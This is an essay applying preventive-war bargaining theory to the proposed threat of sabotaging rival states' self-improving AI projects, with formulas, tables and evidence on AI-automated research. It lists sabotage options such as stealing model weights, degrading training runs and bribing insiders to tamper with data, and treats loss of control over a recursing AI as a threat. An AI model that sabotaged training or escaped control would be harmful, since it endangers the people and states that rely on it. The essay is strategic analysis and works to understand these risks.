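# Preventive War, Shifting Power and the Threat to Sabotage a Rival's Self-Improving AI

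## What is the threat to sabotage self-improving AI, and why compare it with preventive war?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory that great powers might stop one another from gaining dominance through artificial intelligence by threatening to sabotage any rival project that attempts it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term, which is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They present MAIM partly as a proposal and partly as a description of the present, because they hold that the means of sabotage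 already exist and that AI powers are therefore already in this situation.

The nuclear comparison is misleading about timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, because of what an AI project may later allow the rival to do. Carrying out that threat would follow the same reasoning as starting a preventive war, which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists have studied that decision for decades, using bargaining models to work out when a state that expects to fall behind will fight and when it will settle.

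### Recursion and decisive advantage

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about intelligence recursion, or recursion for short, in which AI systems do the research that builds better AI systems, with little or no human work. Alan Turing suggested as early as 1951 that machines with human abilities would soon outstrip us, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine redesigns itself in ever faster rounds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine many AI systems working together as researchers to design the next generation, rather than one program rewriting its own code. They distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers.

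In the paper's example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and someone copies it 10,000 times. Together, the copies match a million researchers in raw working time, but the argument depends only on a tenfold overall speed-up, enough to fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

A million AI researchers might speed up progress only tenfold because they need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) matter about equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(L × C). With computing power fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour gives a tenfold increase in the rate. A laboratory of 1,000 people that added the equivalent of a million more would speed up about 32-fold, without allowing for the fact that each new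 idea tends to be harder to find than the last. The model is crude and nobody has tested it at that scale, but it suggests that a tenfold speed-up is plausible if the AI researchers are as good as the illustration supposes.

A speed-up of that size would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two states are level, and one starts a recursion that makes its AI progress ten times faster. If the other starts its own a year later, it will begin nine years of ordinary progress behind. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a lead could last for years or indefinitely, even if the improvements never become explosive.

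The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage that the leader could gain. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the worst attacks. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance as well. It corresponds to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. According to the paper, recursion is the most likely route to such a monopoly, because a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would speed up all later military invention. Whether any AI lead could defeat nuclear forces is disputed.

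Rivals also have reason to fear that the state running the project will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default outcome of a full-speed recursion with present safeguards, and they think it could end in human extinction. They doubt that this risk would restrain the state running the project, because leaders who think that losing the race is intolerable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. So a state watching a rival's recursion expects to be in danger whether or not the rival keeps control, while states that feared a rising power in earlier centuries had only its success to worry about.

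### What states would threaten to do

The paper calls an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from least to most violent.

| Stage | Example actions, from Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned); quietly degrading training runs; making AI chips fail more often |
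| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking datacentres or the power plants that supply them; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking datacentres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many datacentres at once; threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI |

The authors strongly prefer the less escalatory options and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may not be able to tell whether a hacker or bad luck caused a disappointing result. Bribed or blackmailed insiders could tamper with the training data. The authors think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies.

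Protection, by contrast, is expensive. No current defence would reliably save an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers, insiders and attacks during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues infer from this imbalance that MAIM is the default, which states can create without a treaty as long as they recognise that any rival who finds their project intolerable can disable it.

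A US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against this, saying that China would not wait quietly for such a project to succeed. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, arguing that states would cheat on any pause that nobody could verify or enforce. The threat of sabotage is meant to provide that enforcement.

"Superintelligence Strategy" concedes that the standoff would need upkeep, and it draws heavily on the Cold War for ways to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. AI powers could likewise agree not to fortify their datacentres. They could also build large AI facilities far from cities, as planners once did with missile silos. Each side should make known how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a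 cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that serves consumers. The paper does not favour a stalemate lasting decades, and it expects the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand such inspections.

Two months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, published a more sceptical account. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a similar arrangement, which they call "Threat of Sabotage", as one of four paths the world might take. They grant that it could slow AI development with little cooperation between states, but rate its risk of war as high. They expect it to be stable only while states can see into one another's projects and damage them. Security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals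 but not rival governments. These conditions more or less hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that the conditions may not last.

### Prevention, denial and the difference from MAD

Strategists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A state makes a preemptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. The other side may have no plan to attack, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981.

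Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" by rivals in their abstract, but later describe an AI Manhattan Project as vulnerable to "preemptive attack". "Preventive" is the right word for what they propose, because the danger from a datacentre running self-improving AI lies in what its owner could do months or years later, not in an imminent attack. The precedents they cite are also preventive. Bertrand Russell suggested nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, which matters when judging the claim that states "will act" to disable a threatening project.

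There are also two ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment threatens to inflict pain that outweighs the prize. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the attempt fail. A rough formula shows how they differ. Let V be what a state expects to gain from a successful recursion, K the cost of the project, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and P the punishment the state expects to suffer for trying. The attempt pays if

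(1 − s) × V − K − P > 0.

Denial deters by raising s, and punishment by raising P. MAD is almost entirely punishment, since retaliation does not restore the victim's cities. MAIM is mostly denial, because a ruined training run leaves the rival without the prize. Only the top rung of the ladder, which threatens assets unrelated to AI, is plainly punishment.

The distinction between denial and punishment matters most when the prize is very large. If V is 100 times K and there is no punishment, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 times in 100 to make the rival's attempt not worthwhile. A state that relied on denial alone would need to find and break nearly every project. If it could not, it would also have to threaten a nuclear-armed rival with punishment, meaning harm to things other than its AI.

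The threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying the attacker, so Cold War strategists worried about whether anyone would really do it. Sabotaging a rival's AI would at least remove or postpone the danger it poses. Critics have still questioned whether states would follow through, and proponents of the idea have answered them.

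Nuclear powers can wait because they have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state that suspects its rival of aggressive plans does not have to act on the suspicion. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose the ability to carry out its threat. If the rival's recursion succeeds, the resulting AI might secure the networks that the saboteur meant to hack, or defeat the forces it meant to send. The threatening state must therefore act early, on a forecast of what its rival's research will produce. Such forecasts can be wrong, and a rival that did not believe it was near recursion would see the sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

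### How far AI research is automated now

No laboratory has reported recursion in the strict sense, but AI's share of the work grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines the company's own use of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In October, these agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise. At Anthropic, Claude models led 26% of research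 and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, when about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, however, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

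The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with some 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). AI is still weak at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. So people still choose most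 of the research directions, while AI does a growing share of the work. This gradual change is a problem for a policy of sabotage, because a rival whose AI goes from doing 26% of its research to nearly all of it may never pass a point that outsiders would recognise as the start of recursion.

### The question in two parts

Would the threat of sabotage keep rivals from starting a recursion? If it didn't, would it be rational for a state to carry out the threat, knowing its rival can hit back? The answers depend on each other. A threat that no sensible government would carry out is unlikely to deter anyone. But a government with good reason to attack whatever its rival does can't deter that rival either, since the rival gains nothing by holding back. Deterrence works only if the state would attack a rival that began a recursion and leave it alone otherwise, and the rival believes both.

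## When does a shift in power make war rational?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a state's fear of being overtaken by a rival is only half an explanation for preventive war. A full explanation must also show why the two sides could not make a deal. War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree on a division that reflects their chances of winning. A rising state that is still weak has a strong reason to offer such a deal, since it does not want to be attacked before it has grown.

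### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting does damage worth c_A to A and c_B to B. On average, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B.

Now suppose they divide the territory peacefully and A gets a share x. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − c_A. B, which gets 1 − x, prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, or in other words if x is less than p + c_B. Both prefer peace whenever

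p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war has any cost. A higher p moves the whole range upwards without narrowing it, so a stronger A can demand a larger share.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each player more than $30 and therefore less than $70.

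The room for compromise depends on how large the costs of fighting are relative to the prize. If the players were fighting over $1,000 and the fight still cost $20 each, the range would shrink from 40% of the prize to 4%. A more valuable prize therefore leaves less room for compromise, though always some. Fearon also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states, and that the states can divide the prize or compensate each other. The second assumption may not hold for AI supremacy.

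### Why states miss the bargain

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war between rational states: private information and commitment problems.

Governments have private information about their own forces and their willingness to fight, and they have reasons to hide or exaggerate both. If both players in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Similarly, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew more about its own untested army. But it could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia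 had. The tsar's government offered no real concessions, and Japan attacked.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides have complete information. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, so a deal that both states prefer to war may fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

Better information can prevent a war of miscalculation, but it does not solve a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell uses the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned more. British leaders had been unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, but by that August they were fairly confident that nothing they were willing to concede would satisfy him. Powell also thinks private information is a poor explanation for long civil wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted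 at least five years, by which time the fighters usually had a good idea of each other's strength.

### Why the rising state's promise fails

According to Fearon, preventive war is a commitment problem. In Powell's version of the argument, the disputed territory yields a benefit worth 1 in every period. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, so a benefit one period away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

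The rising state would win a war now with probability p, and from the next period on with probability p + Δ. War eliminates the loser and destroys a share d of every harvest from then on. In each period the declining state proposes a division of the harvest, and the rising state either accepts it or goes to war.

If the declining state attacks now, it has a 1 − p chance of winning what survives. Its expected payoff is

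(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If it waits, the best it can hope for in this period is the whole harvest, worth 1. After the shift, the rising state can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period from a war, so it will accept no less than that in peace. The declining state keeps the rest. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ turns this into

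(1 − p)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)].

Now let δ approach 1, which means that the states care about the future almost as much as the present. The single period in which the declining state could have everything then counts for almost nothing, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

Collecting the terms in (1 − d) gives (1 + Δ)(1 − d) > 1, which is the same as

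**Δ(1 − d) > d.**

The left side of the inequality is what the declining state gains by fighting now, before its odds worsen, which is an extra chance Δ of winning whatever survives the war. The right side is what the war destroys. A patient declining state attacks when the left side is larger.

An example shows why a promise cannot prevent this. Suppose the harvest is worth 100 a year, the two states are evenly matched (p = 0.5), and war destroys a fifth of every harvest. Next year the rising state will be certain to win a war (Δ = 0.5). A war now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year to each side, so both would be better off with a permanent even split, which gives them 50 each. But next year the rising state could take 80 a year by force, so it will no longer settle for 50. The declining state knows that its rival can credibly promise to leave it at most 20 a year, so it fights now, while war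 is still worth 40.

The rising state could try to make up for this by handing over the entire harvest this year. With δ = 0.9, the declining state would get 100 now and a stream worth 180 afterwards, or 280 in total, while attacking is worth 400. The offer would work only if δ were below 0.75. One period in the model is the time the shift takes, so when power shifts quickly, δ is close to 1 and the rising state has little time to make concessions before the shift is complete.

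In this account, neither state is especially greedy or suspicious. Each understands the other's motives perfectly, and the rising state would gain if it could bind itself. The declining state does not expect an attack, but Fearon writes that it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. In his example, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms, not because it expected Iraq to invade America.

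Fearon adds that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit itself to fighting next year instead of giving in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would not need to fight this year. The two states could also avoid war if the rising state can give up some of its new strength. Fearon sees a precedent in classical European diplomacy, where a state that had gained territory might compensate the others.

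### How destructive a war can be

The condition Δ(1 − d) > d is easier to use if we solve it for d. Attack is rational when

d < Δ / (1 + Δ).

The table applies this to two evenly matched states, with p = 0.5. In the middle column, war destroys a fifth of a harvest worth 100, so attacking now is worth 40 a year to the declining state.

| Rising state's later chance of winning | What the declining state keeps in peace, per year | War is rational only if it destroys less than |
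|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (Δ = 0.1) | 52 | 9% |
| 0.7 (Δ = 0.2) | 44 | 17% |
| 0.8 (Δ = 0.3) | 36 | 23% |
| 0.9 (Δ = 0.4) | 28 | 29% |
| 1.0 (Δ = 0.5) | 20 | 33% |

A modest shift in power makes war rational for the declining state only if the war would destroy little of what is at stake. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the declining state should accept its decline unless a war would destroy less than about 9% of what is at stake. Even if that chance rises from 0.5 to 1, war is rational only if it would destroy less than a third.

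The limit also depends on how weak the rising state is today, because Δ cannot exceed 1 − p. If the rising state would now win one war in five, Δ could be as large as 0.8, and a war that destroyed up to 44% of the stakes could be rational. As p approaches zero, the limit approaches one half, so in this model a war that destroys half the stakes or more is never rational.

That result depends on who sets the terms of peace. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's, the rising state makes the demands. Once it is stronger, it demands as much as its rival will accept without fighting, which leaves the declining state no better off than if it had fought at the worse odds. The declining state suffers the losses of a war if it fights now and gives up as much in concessions if it waits, so those losses do much less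 to deter it from attacking.

Which state makes the offers has a large effect on when the declining state attacks. Suppose p = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, with the rest of Powell's set-up unchanged. If the declining state makes the offers, it attacks only when war would destroy less than about 7% of the stakes. If the rising state makes them, the declining state attacks whenever 0.5(1 − d) > 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. This holds when d is less than about 58%.

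The cost of war does not always affect whether a declining state attacks. *Bargaining Model of War*, a 2023 set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes a two-round game in which the rising state makes both demands and neither side discounts the future. War would cost the declining state the same in either round, so it attacks whenever its rival's chance of winning will more than double, whatever that cost is. A smaller rise does not lead to war, because the rising state can offset it by conceding enough in the first round, which is half the game.

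Powell's limits are therefore best read as a strict test. A war passes only if peace would fail even when the declining state gets the best terms its rival could be made to accept. In other cases peace is possible, but it may depend on the stronger side's restraint in bargaining. A state that had just gained the upper hand would probably set the terms itself, and to that extent the table understates the temptation to attack.

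### The general condition

Powell shows that the preventive-war result is one case of a broader rule. Let M₁ be the total that the rising state can secure by fighting, summed over all future periods, and let M₂ be the same total for the declining state. Let B be the value of the whole prize over the same time, which is 1/(1 − δ) in the example above. The current period is t, and the next is t + 1.

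The rising state can hand over everything in the current period. For the future it can credibly promise only what it would be unable to take by force, which is B − M₁(t+1). Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the declining state can get more than this by attacking, it attacks. Rearranged, the condition is

**δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].**

The left side is the power shift over one period, measured by how much more the rising state can secure. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what would be left of the prize after each side received as much as it could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the preventive-war example, war destroys a share d, so avoiding it leaves a surplus of d per period, and the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d as δ approaches 1.

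The rule comes from an earlier paper, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), in which Powell found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and bureaucracy. In one of them, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a coup is worthwhile for a rich elite only during a slump. The poor majority would like to prevent the coup by promising low taxes for years to come, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once the economy recovers, so the elite mounts the coup during the slump.

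Powell thought the direct evidence for this mechanism was strongest in legislatures, where an election can transfer power overnight. Rui de Figueiredo, for example, found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items, when their hold on the legislature was weak. They were using a brief time in power to protect their policies from successors who would otherwise undo them. This supports the logic but gives little indication of how often it leads to war.

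Powell doubted that shifts in power often make war rational. He suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly, although he admitted that realistic values for such a simple model are very hard to find. Fearon gave more weight to the historical record, citing A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both could be right if the shifts that frightened those governments came from armaments, alliances or railways, which can change faster than an economy grows. An intelligence recursion that fitted ten years of AI progress into one would shift power much faster than economic growth does, provided that the lead in AI carried over into military power.

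Speed matters less than Powell's rule suggests. His condition guarantees that bargaining fails, but bargaining can also fail without it. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) analysed shifts over many periods and found that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

Suppose that in the harvest example the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 0.5 to 1 in five yearly steps of 0.1, and war again destroys a fifth of the harvest. No single step is large enough to meet Powell's condition. But peace gives the declining state at most 100 a year for five years and 20 a year forever after. With δ = 0.95, that is worth the same as a steady 38 a year, which is less than the 40 it could get by attacking at once. With δ = 0.9, the first five years count for more, peace is worth about 53 a year, and the state waits. So gradual change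 makes war less likely mainly by giving the rising state more time to compensate its rival, but a declining state that cares enough about the distant future may still attack.

### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell describes another route to war that needs no power shift. Most bargaining models treat peace as free, but states pay for the forces that keep others from attacking, year after year. A state that fought and eliminated its rival could spend that money on something else. Powell finds that if both states are patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever

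d < m₁ + m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are what the two states spend on their armed forces, as shares of their combined resources. If each spends 5%, one of them would rather fight any war that destroys less than 10%. An advantage from arming for an attack and moving first would raise the limit.

In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter the Soviets by staying constantly ready to inflict greater losses than it would suffer. He worried that the cost of doing this indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. Eisenhower never started such a war. A standoff in which each side had to watch the other's AI laboratories indefinitely, and stay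 ready to sabotage them, would impose a similar continuing cost.

### What the model assumes

The preventive-war result treats each state as a single decision-maker that suffers all the losses from a war and receives all the gains, which is not true of real leaders. Powell considers a ruling faction that must share its country's wealth with an opposition and is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose the faction in power keeps 80% of the wealth and its opponents get 20%. The rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace, and a 90% chance if they win a war that they are as likely to win as to lose. By Powell's formula, they prefer war to the best peace the other state would offer if the war destroys less than about 19% of the stakes, even though the balance of power between the two states is not changing. A government can therefore have reasons for war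 when its country has none. Leaders may also avoid a war that would benefit their state if they expect to lose office or their lives in it.

Both states in the model also know p, Δ and d, and agree on them. Fearon shows that preventive war can happen even then, without any misunderstanding. In practice, a government has to guess how much stronger its rival will become, and if it overestimates Δ, it may start a war that the true value would not justify. The model also assumes that neither state chooses the shift in power, as with economic growth. But a state does choose whether to pursue a new weapon or an AI project, and it may hold back if it expects an attack.

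In this model, the winner of a war takes the whole prize for good, the loser disappears, and the power shift never happens. An attack that only delayed the rising state by a year or two would be worth much less, because the declining state would soon face the same choice again, with an angrier rival.

Finally, the lowest payoff in the model is zero, which a state receives whether it loses a war or gives up the whole prize in peace. War in the model can therefore destroy at most the thing in dispute. A nuclear war could destroy far more, including most of the winner's population, and the formula would then make war look more attractive than it is. The opposite error is also possible. A government might regard permanent subjection to a rival, or extinction caused by an AI that the rival failed to control, as much worse than an ordinary defeat. It might then accept a more destructive war than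 the table allows to avoid either outcome.

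## What changes when the rival expects a decisive advantage from recursion?

Powell doubted that preventive war is often rational, because economic growth usually shifts military power too slowly. Several writers on AI think an intelligence recursion would be an exception because it would cause a very large shift within months or a few years, perhaps permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons, according to passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). A state that believed this about a rival's project would face an extreme version of the choice in Powell's model.

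### Why no earlier promise would bind the winner

In the September 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied Fearon's theory to superintelligence. Delaney points out that treaties ordinarily have some force because a state that breaks one may lose trade and military partners. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so only goodwill would lead it to keep its earlier promises. Delaney thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage.

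In this account, other states would have little reason for war if the winner could guarantee them a share of the wealth that superintelligence produced, because they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear exchange.

Making concessions to the declining state in advance would probably not solve the problem. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model the possible spread of a new weapon to a rival. They argue that if the weapon matters enough, the state about to acquire it would have to concede so much beforehand that it would endanger its own survival.

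Delaney adds that AI makes private information harder to uncover. States can use satellites to count tanks and get a fair estimate of a datacentre's capacity, but not to see what algorithms are running inside. The problem will get worse if developers keep their best models to themselves, although a well-placed spy could uncover much of what is hidden.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to shifting power as the theory predicts. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a two-stage bargaining game in which one player's chance of winning a fight rose between the stages. That player made an offer in each stage, and the other accepted it or fought. The declining player started fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit itself, and when the players could communicate or played repeatedly. Recursion between hostile governments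 might combine a very large shift in power with no means of commitment, though laboratory players have far less to lose than governments do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument against an American race for superintelligence. Supporters of racing assume that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia have as strong a reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one.

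Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if the leap in military capability were sudden and undermined nuclear deterrence. A gradual improvement would give other states time to keep up or interfere. A rival that expected both conditions to hold might gamble on a limited attack using hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. The United States might not retaliate with its full nuclear force, since it would also want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", though it would be preventive.

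The paper describes three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its adversaries might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs vast datacentres. Or the adversaries might expect to win, but they would expect this only if the race were very close, which would leave no time for safety work.

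Simple arithmetic supports the last of these possibilities. Suppose one side is sure to win the race and take everything, and ignore the time before then. A state that waits can expect a share s of the stakes, where s is its chance of winning the race. If it starts an evenly matched war that ends the race, it can expect 0.5(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that the war destroys. If its chance in the race is 50%, no destructive war is worthwhile. If its chance is 30%, it gains from a war that destroys less than 40% of the stakes, and if its chance is 10%, the limit is 80%. The temptation to attack is therefore greatest for a state that has fallen far behind in AI but could still fight its rival on equal terms. Bas and Coe likewise find that when neither side has a new weapon, war is more likely if one of them has a better chance of getting it.

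Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which the players who were behind regularly started direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence of how governments would act, because their leaders would be risking real cities. Katzke and Futerman also say explicitly that they assume a decisive advantage without arguing for one. Their conclusion that states would be in danger if they believed in such an advantage does not require the belief to be true.

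### When a later war would cost the winner little

In the earlier harvest example, the declining state kept 20 out of 100 even when its rival was certain to win any later war, because the rival would have lost that much by fighting. An AI advantage could remove this remaining bargaining power. If the rival could disable the declining state's forces and take over its economy undamaged, it would lose nothing by fighting and would have no reason to leave the declining state anything.

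Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost sure to get what it wants, from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which also lets it do so while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might still leave its rival alone so that it could keep trading, or to avoid diverting resources from its own rapid growth. A few of the rival's surviving nuclear weapons might also be able to reach the state's cities.

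Neither Powell nor Delaney makes the calculation that follows, which is new arithmetic on Powell's formula. Let d be the share of the stakes that a war today would destroy, and d′ the share that a war after the recursion would destroy. After the shift, the declining state keeps only 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d′) per period. It attacks now if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d′)].

Suppose the states are evenly matched today (p = 0.5), the rising state will be certain to win after the shift (p + Δ = 1), and δ = 0.95. The condition becomes

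0.5(1 − d) > 0.05 + 0.95d′.

| Share that a later war would destroy (d′) | What the declining state keeps after the shift, from a harvest of 100 | War today is rational if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a war today | 31, at the limit | 31% |
| 20% | 20 | 52% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| Nothing | 0 | 90% |

In Powell's original version, a war that destroyed half the stakes was never rational. That limit no longer holds once a later war would destroy less than a war now. In the bottom row, a war that destroyed 80% of the stakes would still give the declining state an average of 10 a year, while waiting would give it the equivalent of 5 a year.

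The table assumes that the declining state sets the terms of peace. If the rising state set them, it would leave the declining state nothing once it was certain to win, and the limit would be 90% whatever the value of d′. So the declining state is safer under a merely decisive advantage only if it can bargain for part of what the winner saves by not fighting. Whether d′ could come close to zero against a state with nuclear weapons is disputed.

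### How sure a government would have to be

These limits also assume that the declining state is certain its rival will succeed. Suppose instead that the recursion brings full dominance with probability q, at no cost to the winner, and otherwise changes nothing. If nothing changes, the declining state keeps 1 − p(1 − d) per period, as in an ordinary standoff. It attacks if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q)[1 − p(1 − d)].

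With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 as before, the state needs to be this confident before it attacks:

| Share that a war today would destroy | War is rational only if the chance of dominance (q) exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 70% | 88% |

Doubt about whether the rival will become dominant therefore removes much of the case for a very destructive war. A government that gave its rival an even chance of dominance should accept a war only if the war would destroy less than about 29% of the stakes. If the chance is one in ten, the limit is about 2%, and almost any war would be a mistake.

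Informed people disagree by about that much. Delaney's estimate is above 50%, but a reader who had looked into the same question replied that it was below 10%, because hardly any of the military capabilities people imagine would reliably defeat a nuclear arsenal. Their estimates are not quite the same as q, because they assume that the superintelligence already exists, and a recursion might not produce one. However, q should also include the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues argue would also threaten other states' survival.

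Bas and Coe model this kind of uncertainty. Most models of preventive war assume that both sides know exactly how power will shift, but in theirs a state may or may not obtain the new weapon in any given period. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and durable. Because governments act on forecasts, a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or hold back and then suffer a large one.

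Bas and Coe's main example is the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946, President Truman wrote himself a note that included dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. Bas and Coe find some evidence that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviets to need a long time to copy the bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949. Some historians put more weight on moral qualms, or on American forces being unprepared for war. If Bas and Coe are right, underestimating Soviet progress helped keep the peace. A government that wrongly thought its rival was close to successful recursion would be making the opposite error.

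### If nuclear war is worse than subjugation

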